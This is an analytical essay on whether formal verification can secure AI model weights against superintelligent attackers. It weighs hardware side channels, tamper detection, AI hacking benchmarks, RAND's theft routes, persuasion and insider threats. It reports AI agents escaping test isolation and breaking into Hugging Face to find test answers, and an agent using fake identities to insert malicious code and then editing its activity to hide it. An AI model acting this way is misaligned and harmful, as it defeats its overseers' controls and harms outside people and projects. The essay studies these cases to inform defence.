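> ∀ *M*<sub>1</sub>, *M*<sub>2</sub>: if *M*<sub>1</sub> =<sub>L</sub> *M*<sub>2</sub>, then contract(*p*, *M*<sub>1</sub>) = contract(*p*, *M*<sub>2</sub>)

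Together, the two statements imply that the attacker can't distinguish memories that differ only in their secrets. Programmers can do their part without seeing the processor's blueprints, and chip designers can do theirs without knowing what software will run.

The choice of contract determines whether the processor's designers or the programmers have the harder job of preventing leaks. A processor that guesses ahead will violate a contract that lists only the branches and addresses of the real run. It may satisfy one that also lists the addresses it uses after a wrong guess, but then programmers must ensure that even wrongly guessed paths never reveal a secret, which takes more work and usually makes the code slower.

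In 2023 Guarnieri and others proved that three small open-source processors satisfy contracts of this kind. These are far simpler than the processors in data centres. AMD, Intel and Nvidia don't publish their designs, so researchers have to test commercial processors from outside, which can reveal leaks but can't prove there are none. They generate random programs, look for pairs of runs that match under the contract, and measure whether the processor behaves differently between the two runs. In 2025 a team from Microsoft and ETH Zurich used this method to find new leaks in AMD processors, which AMD then acknowledged and patched.

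Intel and Arm now each offer a setting under which they promise that the instructions on a published list take the same time whatever the data. On Apple's M3 processor, Arm's setting also switches off the feature that GoFetch exploited, but on the M1 and M2 it doesn't. A program could therefore follow the rules, use the official setting and still leak its keys on an M1 or M2.

Even the proofs for open-source processors are about a digital description of the chip, in which hw(*p*, *M*) is usually the clock cycle at which each event happens. Hertzbleed exploits changes in how long a cycle lasts, which this description leaves out. To cover the attack, somebody would have to add power and temperature to the description and prove the first statement again.

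### Timing and seL4

A group that includes Gernot Heiser has worked on timing for seL4 since the 2010s. Instead of asking what each instruction reveals, the group tries to stop separate programs from sharing anything whose state affects speed. Heiser and colleagues call this time protection. It involves four main steps:

1. When the kernel switches from one program to another, it resets the caches and other memories inside the processor core, so the next program finds no traces.
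2. It divides the larger caches that several cores share, so each program uses its own part.
3. It gives each program its own copy of most of the kernel, because the kernel's code leaves traces too.
4. It makes every switch take the same length of time, since the reset itself takes longer if the previous program was busy.

In tests the method closed many leaks but not all, because ordinary processors had no instruction to reset everything. Researchers in Zurich and Sydney then added such an instruction to an open-source processor and closed the leaks they could measure, with little loss of speed. They have also published proofs that an operating system built this way prevents such leaks in a simplified model of the hardware. Barthe describes a similar, earlier proof that one virtual machine can get no information about another in a model that includes caches, even if the attacker controls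 when each machine runs and what the cache discards.

Time protection is promising because it needs few assumptions about how a cache works. The proof requires only that a reset clears everything and that the partitions are separate. But the verified version of seL4 does not include time protection, and mainstream processor makers haven't adopted the reset instruction it needs. Time protection also does not protect against Rowhammer or an interposer.

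### Hardware that detects tampering

Tegmark and Omohundro propose that every sensitive device contain provably compliant hardware, surrounded by sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. If the sensors detected tampering, the device would warn the others in its network and erase its cryptographic keys. Ultimately, they would like a proof that the sensors detect "every physically possible attack".

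Erasing keys is a good idea for the server with the weights. If the disks hold only an encrypted copy, the server can make it useless during a break-in by erasing a 32-byte key, whereas destroying a terabyte of data might take several minutes. However, in 2008 researchers at Princeton showed that memory chips keep their contents for minutes without power if someone cools them first, which is one reason to include a temperature sensor.

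Some of the hardware already exists. In the late 1990s IBM sold a small security module, the 4758, that stored keys inside a sensitive mesh with sensors for temperature, voltage and radiation, and erased them if it detected anything abnormal. It was the first device to reach the highest level of the US government's security standard for such modules, a level that also requires a formal model of the device's design. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton at the University of Cambridge extracted keys from one without setting off any sensor. They sent a sequence of commands that its software allowed, then completed the attack with a circuit board that cost about $1,000. IBM fixed the software, and there is no public record of anyone getting through the mesh.

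Tamper detection can work well in a small box, but a server that runs a large AI model is much harder to enclose. A server with eight modern GPUs uses about 10 kilowatts, nearly all of which becomes heat, and it needs openings for cooling, power and network cables. The keys could stay in a small module, but the GPUs always need the weights, or at least a way to decrypt them, so an attacker who reads GPU memory doesn't need to touch the module. Either the tamper sensors would have to surround the whole server, or the GPUs would have to keep their memory encrypted in a way that withstands attacks such as TEE.fail.

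False alarms are another problem. If a company has 10,000 protected devices and each has one false alarm per century, about two devices a week will erase their keys. The company therefore needs backup keys, stored and protected somewhere else. An attacker could also set off the sensors on purpose, and Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that this could become a way to shut systems down. For model weights, though, an attacker who can only destroy a copy is much less of a problem than one who can steal it.

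The proof is harder to produce than the sensors. A sensor responds only when a quantity passes some threshold, so the proof has to show that an attacker who stays below every threshold can't do anything useful. That requires a list of every physical effect that could carry information out of the device or change what it does. Before Hertzbleed, a careful engineer might have left power use off the list of things a remote attacker can measure.

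### Modelling the physics of memory

Omohundro brought up Rowhammer himself in the discussion of his 2024 post with Goldhaber. He describes the existing defences as "fairly hacky" and thinks a full solution will probably need a formal model of the electromagnetic and material physics of the memory chip. People could use it to identify every dangerous pattern of memory access, then automatically translate each program, with a proof, into an equivalent one that never produces such a pattern. Because the attacker's own program does the hammering, the machine would have to refuse to run any untranslated program, which fits well with proof-carrying code.

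He also says that the model only has to give limits that are certain to contain the hardware's real behaviour, rather than predict that behaviour exactly. For a memory cell, the limits might be a range for its remaining charge, and the proof would show that this range never reaches the point at which the bit flips.

Limits like this can become too wide to be useful. Omohundro gives the example of *x* − *x*, where *x* is known only to lie between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but a method that treats each *x* as a separate number must allow for 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, so it gives a range from −1 to 1. In a long calculation, such errors accumulate until the range includes every possible value. Better methods track how the quantities depend on each other, but they take much more computing. Omohundro expects AI to find good limits where simple methods fail.

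A more modest version of his idea is already in progress. Suppose a memory cell keeps its value as long as programs activate the rows around it fewer than *N* times between refreshes. If a chip counts activations for every row and refreshes the neighbours before the total reaches *N*, there is a short proof that no bit flips. The standards body for memory added optional counters of this kind to DDR5 in 2024. The proof depends on physics only through *N*, which engineers have to measure. *N* varies between chips and has been falling as cells get smaller, from about 139,000 in 2014 to about 4,800 for some chips in 2020.

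In 2023, researchers at ETH Zurich published RowPress, which showed that keeping a row open for longer, rather than opening it more often, also flips bits in neighbouring rows and can need far fewer activations. A proof based on counting activations would have been valid for its model but wrong about the chip. Some proposed defences also track how long a row stays open, but designers knew to do this only after the effect was discovered.

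Omohundro concedes that an adversary may be able to break a model's assumptions by acting at a deeper level of physics than the model describes. In his example, engineers have good models of how steel bends, but someone who interferes with a beam's manufacture can make it fail under a load the models allow. He concludes that formal models must also include the ways their own assumptions could fail. This is good advice, but each added level has its own assumptions, so the process stops only at the laws of physics or when people decide that the remaining risks are small enough. Nobody can calculate the behaviour of a whole chip from the laws of physics, so for now people always have to decide which risks to accept.

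### A bet about a lock

One project that Goldhaber and Omohundro suggest in their 2024 post is a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. A lock is much simpler than a memory chip, but an attacker can likewise use physics that the designer ignored. In an ordinary lock, the key lifts several pins to the right heights. Five pins with ten possible heights each allow 100,000 keys, but small imperfections let a picker feel when each pin is right, so they can solve one pin at a time and try at most 50 positions. Omohundro would separate the part that reads the shape of the key from the part that checks it, so that nothing the picker can reach reveals anything about the correct key.

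Hatfield-Dodds doubted that anyone would succeed, or even try, and in 2024 he and Goldhaber agreed on a bet. Goldhaber staked $1,000 against $10,000 from Hatfield-Dodds, on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless there is a formally verified design for a mechanical lock, with a proof that nobody can pick it mechanically, and somebody has made at least three working copies.
- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and people who try to pick the lock must be able to study it in advance.
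- If such a lock exists, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it. Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds, and Goldhaber wins if they make credible attempts and fail.
- If the result is unclear, or nobody makes a serious attempt, each gives half of his stake to charity.

Goldhaber and Hatfield-Dodds left the definition of "pick" partly open. One commenter asked about a key-shaped device with pressure sensors and electronically controlled moving parts. Another replied that any definition would have unforeseen gaps, and that finding a good one was a large part of the challenge. Goldhaber and Hatfield-Dodds asked the team that runs the website LessWrong to settle any dispute.

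At those stakes, the bet was worthwhile for Goldhaber only if his chance of winning was above 1 in 11, or about 9%. He later wrote that his estimate had fallen below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. By early October 2026 nobody seems to have announced a lock that would qualify, so Hatfield-Dodds will probably win at the end of the year. If he does, that will mostly be evidence that few people are working on proofs about physical objects, since nobody will have tried and failed to build the lock.

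## Whether a proof binds a more capable adversary

The fourth premise, in Tegmark and Omohundro's words, is that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible". This is true of anything a theorem describes, but a theorem describes a physical machine like the login server only if the machine satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

A security theorem has this form:

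> *A*<sub>1</sub> ∧ *A*<sub>2</sub> ∧ … ∧ *A*<sub>*n*</sub> → *S*

*S* is the specification, such as the entry rule. The *A*s are assumptions, for example that memory keeps what was written to it and that nobody can forge a signature. The proof establishes that the *A*s together imply *S*. To conclude that *S* holds for the server in the data centre, we also have to know that every *A* is true of that server, which the proof does not show. If an intruder gets in without a valid key, the theorem is still true, but at least one assumption was false.

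If the assumptions hold, the guarantee is as strong as Tegmark and Omohundro claim. The proof covers every possible message to the server, including one that a superintelligence spent a year composing. Neither testing nor expert review can cover every message.

Tegmark and Omohundro add that even if our universe were a computer simulation, faster-than-light travel would be provably impossible inside it. This comparison works against them, because the rules of a simulated world hold only while the computer running it carries them out correctly. In 2016 a video game player known as SethBling used only the standard controllers to turn *Super Mario World* into a copy of another game, *Flappy Bird*. By moving Mario in a precise sequence, he exploited bugs that let him write a few hundred bytes of new code into the console's memory, which the rules of Mario's world don't allow.

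### The argument from completeness

In their second argument, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude from Gödel's completeness theorem that a system without a safety proof can always be made to fail.

The theorem applies to first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "for every" and "there is". A theory is a list of axioms, and a model of the theory is any structure, real or imaginary, in which all the axioms are true. Every statement that is true in all models of a theory can be proved from its axioms, so a statement that can't be proved is false in at least one model.

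Here the axioms describe the server, and the statement is a safety property. If the property cannot be proved from the axioms, some possible machine fits the description but violates the property.

The argument needs computers to have finitely many states. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, and unlocks the server if it finds one. If there is no contradiction, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the server stays locked forever, but set theory can't prove this because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, it can't prove its own consistency. The completeness theorem still gives a model in which the server unlocks, but only after a number of steps larger than any ordinary whole number, which no real computer can take. On a finite machine the search ends when the memory is full, so a proof that the server stays locked does exist,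 though it may be far too long to write down.

The machine in the counterexample may not be the machine in the data centre, and finiteness doesn't solve this bigger problem. Let *D* be the set of runs the description allows, *R* the set of runs the real machine can produce, and *S* the set of runs that meet the specification. *X* ⊆ *Y* means that everything in *X* is also in *Y*.

- A proof shows that *D* ⊆ *S*. The real machine is then safe if *R* ⊆ *D*, meaning that the description covers everything the machine can do.
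- If there is no proof, some run in *D* violates the specification. An attacker can use it only if that run is also in *R*.

Suppose the server numbers its sessions with a 64-bit counter, and we want to prove that no two sessions ever get the same number. The counter returns to zero after 2<sup>64</sup> sessions, so the property is false for the server as described and can't be proved. But at a million sessions per second, this would take about 585,000 years. The description sets no limit on how long the server runs, so it allows a run that no real server could complete. The proof is easy if we add the assumption that the server opens fewer than 2<sup>64</sup> sessions.

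Engineers often make *D* too large on purpose, as Omohundro recommends for hardware. A proof that uses such a description is trustworthy because *R* ⊆ *D*, but a failed proof is only weak evidence of a real violation, since the supposed violation may be one of the many runs in *D* that never happen. The argument from completeness is therefore weak for these descriptions.

A violation that the real machine allows may still be impossible to find. Guessing a private key would violate the rule "no outsider ever learns the private key", but a superintelligence is no more likely than anyone else to guess a random number. Tegmark and Omohundro are right to treat the lack of a proof as a warning for ordinary software, but the reason is that flaws in such software have been common and often easy to find, not Gödel's theorem.

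### Random faults and deliberate search

A successful proof can fail to protect the server if the real machine does something that the description leaves out. This omission matters more if someone is looking for it. Suppose one particular 64-bit value triggers a fault. Random values arriving at a billion per second would take about 585 years on average to hit it, but an attacker who reads the code might find it in an afternoon. Omohundro similarly says that ordinary probability is enough for uncertain events that an adversary can't affect, but not for events that only look random and that an adversary can influence.

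Suppose a proof rests on twenty independent assumptions, each with a 99% chance of being true. The chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 18%. If each false assumption had a 1% chance per year of letting someone in by accident, the yearly risk from accidents would be about 0.2%. An attacker able to find and exploit any false assumption would have an 18% chance of getting in.

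A weaker attacker, who finds any given gap with probability *q*, has a 1 − (1 − 0.01*q*)<sup>20</sup> chance of getting in. This is 2% when *q* is 10%, and 9.5% when *q* is 50%. A more capable attacker has a higher *q*, but *q* can't exceed 100%, so even unlimited intelligence can't raise the chance above 18%. The fourth premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. The proof limits what extra intelligence can achieve, without making the server immune, and that limit depends only on the assumptions.

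These numbers are invented. Whether the assumptions are independent matters little, because the chance that all twenty hold is between 80% and 99% however they are related. The 99% assigned to each assumption matters much more. To bring the total risk down to 1%, each assumption would need a 99.95% chance of being true, and nobody knows how to measure that for an assumption like "this list of side channels is complete". seL4's developers have said that one of their own assumptions is false.

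Some assumptions, such as that certain mathematical problems are hard, also become less safe as attackers improve. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that in December 2026 the US National Security Agency described discoveries by leading AI companies, alongside possible advances in quantum computing, as a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information.

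Defenders of verification can reply that a verified server should be compared with an unverified one. If the unverified server depends on 200 assumptions, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is false is 87%. Proving 180 of them reduces that chance to 18%. Verification also produces a list of the remaining assumptions, so the server's defenders can check them before it goes online, with AI as good as the attackers'. If they find and repair nine out of ten false assumptions, the risk falls to about 2%.

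This is a good reply, but it has limits. Attackers can read the same list, some gaps are in memory chips that nobody can patch, and the list omits any assumption that nobody noticed. Even so, an owner who expects very capable attackers has more reason to want a proof than one who expects only accidents.

### Classes of attacker

Omohundro ties every security claim to a class of attackers. Tegmark and Omohundro call for hardware that is provably safe against "specified levels of attack", but also for proofs that hold against anything a superintelligent adversary might do. These demands are compatible if the class of attackers is defined by access and resources, meaning what the attacker can send, compute and touch. The proof then covers every strategy available within those limits, including strategies no human would think of.

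An intelligent attacker may find a way to get more access than the proof assumed, as Hertzbleed and Rowhammer showed. Omohundro would like chips that provably implement the intended digital model, so that the attacker has no lower layer to exploit.

For the login server, the classes might look like this:

| The attacker can | What the proof has to cover | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| Send any message, with limited computing power | The code from the network to the login decision, assuming that signatures are hard to forge | Done for a garage-door opener |
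| Also run programs on the server | Leaks through shared hardware, and memory errors | Leaks only, for small processors and simplified models |
| Also open the case | Every wire, chip and tamper sensor | Small security modules exist, without a proof of this kind |
| Do anything the laws of physics allow | Every physical way to copy the weights or obtain a key | Nobody has written the specification |

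Omohundro wants the last class for the most critical infrastructure, and he thinks current physics is sufficient for it. In his view, the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity predict the result of every experiment on Earth at energies below about 10<sup>11</sup> electronvolts per particle. Breaking a chemical bond takes less than 10 electronvolts. The Large Hadron Collider exceeds the limit, but it needs a ring of magnets 27 kilometres long, so an attacker is unlikely to reach such energies unnoticed.

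Omohundro is probably right that attackers won't need unknown physics, but this helps less than it seems to, because Spectre, Rowhammer and every other hardware attack described so far obey the known laws. The missing part is a derivation of a particular chip's behaviour from those laws. In the discussion where he made this argument, a critic replied that physicists use different approximations for different materials and rely on experiments to choose them, and doubted that anyone who knew only the basic laws could work out in detail how water freezes. Others thought this too pessimistic about physics, but some of them agreed that it was a problem for formal verification.

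The laws of physics also allow an agent to guess a private key, to have seen it already, or to threaten the person who holds it. The claim that no physically possible agent can ever log in without authorisation is therefore false for any server that accepts keys, and cannot be proved. A provable claim has to allow a tiny chance of success and set some limit on the attacker's resources.

Physics does supply a few such limits. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at room temperature. Trying all 2<sup>252</sup> possible Ed25519 keys, and erasing one bit per try, would take about 2 × 10<sup>55</sup> joules, which is more than a hundred billion stars like the Sun produce in their lifetimes. But the best known attack needs only about 2<sup>126</sup> steps, and the minimum energy for those is about what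 a large power station produces in eight years. Real computers need vastly more energy, so the keys are safe for now, but that safety doesn't follow from a law of nature. A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid Landauer's limit.

### How good AI attackers have become

The best AI systems got much better at finding gaps during 2026. Most published tests involve unverified systems, so they are evidence about *q*, not about the strength of proofs.

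The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tests new AI models by having them attack simulated company networks. One of these networks, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version had completed it in 6 of 10. That version also solved a second network, which no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts. But both networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them, so these tests don't show whether a model can get past a login.

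Some people thought the concern about Mythos was exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests. This was a reasonable ground for doubting how special Mythos was, but it also meant that more than one company had a model this capable.

AISI's next test was much more like the login server. AISI spent five months building a network called Zero Energy with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. The network had strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. The models began without an account and had to gain administrative control of the systems in a research department. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every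 completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network in all 12 attempts. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The cost was also low. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, so a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 runs. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attackers more than it changes their goals. That increase alone is a problem for an owner who relies on rare gaps staying hidden.

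The result has important limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against helping with attacks. Nobody was defending the network, one of Windows' main protections for stored credentials was turned off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. However, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

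AISI also found that its router was misconfigured, which let the models reach protected internal services more easily than the designers intended. Specialists had designed and reviewed this network as a security test, but the real network still differed from the design. A proof about the design would therefore not have accurately described the network the models were attacking.

There is less evidence about AI attacks on verified software. The Claude agent that attacked the verified version of zlib found faults only outside the proved code, and OpenAI's internal models found faults in Lean's proof checker. Both results fit the calculation with twenty assumptions, since the faults were in what the proofs took for granted. Nobody seems to have published a test of the newest models against a complete verified system like DARPA's helicopter. Such a test would address the fourth premise more directly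 than anything so far.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could exploit software flaws. The AI agents in these tests were supposed to have no internet access and mostly no contact with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they gained both through an internal service that supplies software packages, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also broke into real systems during testing.

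The agents' persistence is relevant to the fourth premise. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Agents that couldn't succeed within the test's rules looked for a way around them. A verified login would put an attacker in the same position, because no message gets past it, and a persistent attacker would look for whatever the proof doesn't cover.

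OpenAI's account is detailed enough to ask which parts of the break-in a proof of the entry rule would have prevented:

| What the agents used | Would a proof of the entry rule have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| Working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet | No, because the credentials were valid |
| Unknown flaws in how Hugging Face's servers processed data | Only if the proof covered the programs that process data as well as the login |
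| Further credentials taken from those servers | No, although the agents couldn't have taken them without the flaws |
| A flaw that gave them administrator rights in OpenAI's package service | Yes, because the rule requires permission as well as a valid credential |
| The package service's own internet connection | No, because the service was allowed to use it |

A proof about logins alone would have changed little at Hugging Face. A proof that also covered the programs handling users' data would probably have limited the agents to what the exposed accounts were allowed to do. That would have prevented most of the damage, but such a proof is much larger than the one Tegmark and Omohundro's sentence suggests.

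At OpenAI, isolation failed because an assumption was false. The agents' environment was cut off from the internet, but it could reach a package service that was connected to it. It would have been possible to prove that the environment sent messages only to that service, but this wouldn't have helped. A proof could have helped if it had covered what the service did in response, which requires a rule about information flow as well as access.

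The official reports attribute the incident to more than faulty software. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who led the response to an outage in July didn't understand the significance of this. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the models pursued goals their developers did not intend) as of security. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

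Human attackers, too, commonly get in with valid credentials. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* cites the NCSC's annual review as finding that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, including the misuse of valid accounts.

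## What the property would do for AI safety

If the first four premises are true, the server holding the model weights enforces the entry and enrolment rules at every interface against any attacker who can't open the case, and the programs that need the weights never pass them on directly. How much safer this makes AI depends on the threats that remain.

The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights and says that attackers have already used the vast majority of them. The table sorts all 38 by what the proof would do about them. "Narrowed" means that the proof blocks only some versions of the route, or blocks it on the server but not elsewhere, such as on an administrator's laptop.

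| RAND's category | Closed | Narrowed | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | none | Flaws the victim hasn't patched; reported flaws without a full patch; newly found flaws; a large stock of secret flaws | none |
| Compromising credentials | Guessing passwords | Gaining further privileges | Deceiving people; using exposed credentials |
| Undermining access control | Weak encryption or authentication; back doors; coding errors | none | Stealing secrets that a login protocol relies on |
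| Bypassing the main defences | Weaker ways to log in | Wrong settings | Less secure copies of the weights |
| AI-specific | Flaws in machine-learning software | Sabotaged machine-learning components; prompts that make a program run code | Reconstructing the model from its answers; training an imitation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | none | Reaching isolated networks; wiretaps | Side channels |
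| Physical access | none | none | All seven, from planted devices to a military takeover |
| Supply chain | Code written by others | Outside services and equipment | Suppliers who hold information |
| Human intelligence | none | none | All five, including bribery, extortion and planting an employee |

The proof would close seven attack routes, narrow eleven and leave twenty open. Some of these classifications are debatable, and the totals don't measure risk, since a military takeover and an unpatched flaw each count as one route. The closed routes include the kinds of fault behind regreSSHion and the XZ back door, so the proof would do what Tegmark and Omohundro want. But RAND warns that strong security against one category of attack doesn't protect an organisation from the others.

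In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND apply the same method to the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper to train, and count 44 routes. From 2012 to 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. People keep these techniques in documents, chat messages and memory, so a rival can learn one from a conversation without accessing the server.

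A rival who has the techniques and enough chips can train a similar model without stealing anything. Some companies also publish their weights, and published models have usually trailed the best private ones by months rather than years. Keeping one set of weights secret therefore mostly delays others from getting a similar model. The delay can still be valuable, especially if the model is unusually dangerous and other people need time to prepare for it.

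### Stolen credentials

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries. Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of cases, by phishing in 16% and by misusing credentials in 13%. Another 6% began with pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to win somebody's trust, often over the phone. So about 35% began with a deceived person or a misused credential, slightly more than the 31% that began with a software flaw.

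These figures support Tegmark and Omohundro's case more than older ones would have. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), flaws replaced stolen credentials in first place for the first time in the report's 19 years, and the data mostly predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws. But Security Point Break (2026) notes that the share for credentials fell partly because Verizon began counting pretexting separately.

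The security company Mandiant found much the same in its own investigations. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) reports that 32% of the intrusions it investigated in 2025 began with a flaw, 11% with voice phishing and 6% with phishing emails. The pattern was very different for attacks on cloud services, according to SecurityWeek:

- voice phishing: 23%
- a compromised supplier or other third party: 17%
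- stolen credentials: 16%
- email phishing: 15%
- insiders: 14%
- software flaws: 6%

Two criminal groups account for much of the voice phishing, so these numbers could change quickly. But the numbers may show what happens when flaws become harder to exploit. Large cloud providers patch their own systems quickly, and attackers who can't find a flaw can phone the help desk. If a proof removed every flaw from the login server, some of the attackers who now exploit them would give up, and others would target people and credentials instead. Subtracting 31% from the number of breaches would therefore overstate the benefit.

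Attackers already inside a network often don't need software flaws. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, from a non-profit that publishes security standards, reports that 83% of incidents in which attackers gained extra privileges involved no software vulnerability. In those incidents, the attackers used excessive permissions, wrong settings and other people's credentials.

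Kutscher also describes attackers who steal the session cookies and access tokens that web services issue after a successful login, so the attacker never has to log in. Something similar can happen with ssh, where administrators often keep their private keys in a program called an agent, which signs login messages on request. If an administrator lets an intermediate machine use the agent, anyone who controls that machine can request signatures too. The private key never leaves the administrator's laptop, but the server receives a valid signature, so the attacker gets in without breaking the entry rule.

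These surveys mostly describe criminals who want money from ordinary companies. A group trying to steal the weights of a leading AI model might be a state intelligence service, which can afford secret flaws as well as bribes. The share of breaches that begin in each way is a poor guide to how such an attacker would choose to break in.

### Persuasion and deception

A proof about the server doesn't limit what an attacker can persuade an administrator to do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive AI has become in four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

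The human persuaders were 132 ordinary people, 87 of the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with the control group, ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 points, the tournament's best by 7.2 and the debaters by 8.3. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

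The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters had eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them and still lost by 4.1 points. But when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero.

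That result matters for the login server because an AI posing as a colleague has to write like one, which would make it only about as persuasive as a coached champion debater. This is still a serious problem, since an attacker can run thousands of copies and contact every employee at once. But changing someone's view of a policy is very different from getting them to hand over a key they have promised to protect. The closest the experiments came to testing a costly action was with charity donations, where AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers.

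Wei Dai has raised a harder version of this problem, in which somebody builds an impregnable fortress and a hostile AI then convinces them to give up their goals with a persuasive but wrong argument. Dai asks whether they have kept their property rights. An administrator who copies out the weights after such a conversation has obeyed the entry rule, and it is hard to see how the copying could violate any rule about credentials.

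AI agents have already tried to deceive people in the real world without anyone telling them to. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes agents that acted against real people and organisations during a test of their hacking skills. AISI had given them open internet access and switched off some safety filters. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports 19 unauthorised actions in ten of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

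In the most serious case, which lasted about 34 hours, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities. One claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and another thanked it for the independent review. When somebody publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and AISI knows of no real harm.

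This is close to what Jia Tan did to XZ Utils, except that it took a day and a half instead of two years, and it failed. Proof-carrying code would help a good deal. If a project accepted only code with a proof that it met a good specification, fake reviewers could not get a back door in by praising it, however many there were. But the agent also sent files directly to people and tried to trick them, or their AI coding tools, into running the files. Proof-carrying code would stop that only if the recipients' machines also refused to run unproved programs.

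### Insiders

An employee with a valid key and permission to read the weights satisfies the rule "no access without valid credentials", whatever their intentions. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about many routes of attack, such as side channels, but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts rated bribery, planted employees and similar threats to algorithmic insights as highly feasible for every level of attacker, from amateurs to the best-funded states.

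Insider cases are a small share of recorded breaches. Verizon puts misuse of privileges at 3%, but companies may never notice an employee who copies files they are allowed to read. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. According to prosecutors, he copied text from internal files into a note-taking app on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, all without needing to break into anything.

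The usual remedy is to require two people. This is easy to add to the specification:

> If *e*<sub>*j*</sub> = read(*s*, *r*), then session *s* earlier presented valid credentials for two different accounts, *a* and *a*′, both permitted to read *r*, with no logout or revocation in between.

Suppose the server has ten administrators, and each independently has a 1% chance per year of being compromised. The chance that at least one is compromised in a year is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 10%, and the chance that at least two are is about 0.4%. Under these assumptions, changing one line of the specification to require two administrators instead of one cuts the risk by a factor of more than 20. The figures are invented, and 0.4% is too low if one dishonest administrator can recruit another or if the same phishing message fools both.

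A proof is more useful when the server also requires a two-person check. On an ordinary server, a single administrator with root access can usually switch off the check, and so can an attacker who finds a flaw in it. Neither can do so on a server with a proof that covers every interface. Making the two-person policy hard to bypass may be the verified login's most important contribution against insiders.

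### AI agents with valid credentials

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a problem he called the confused deputy. A computer company let its customers run a compiler, and a customer could name a file in which the compiler should save debugging information. The compiler also had permission to write in a system directory that held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. One customer gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it.

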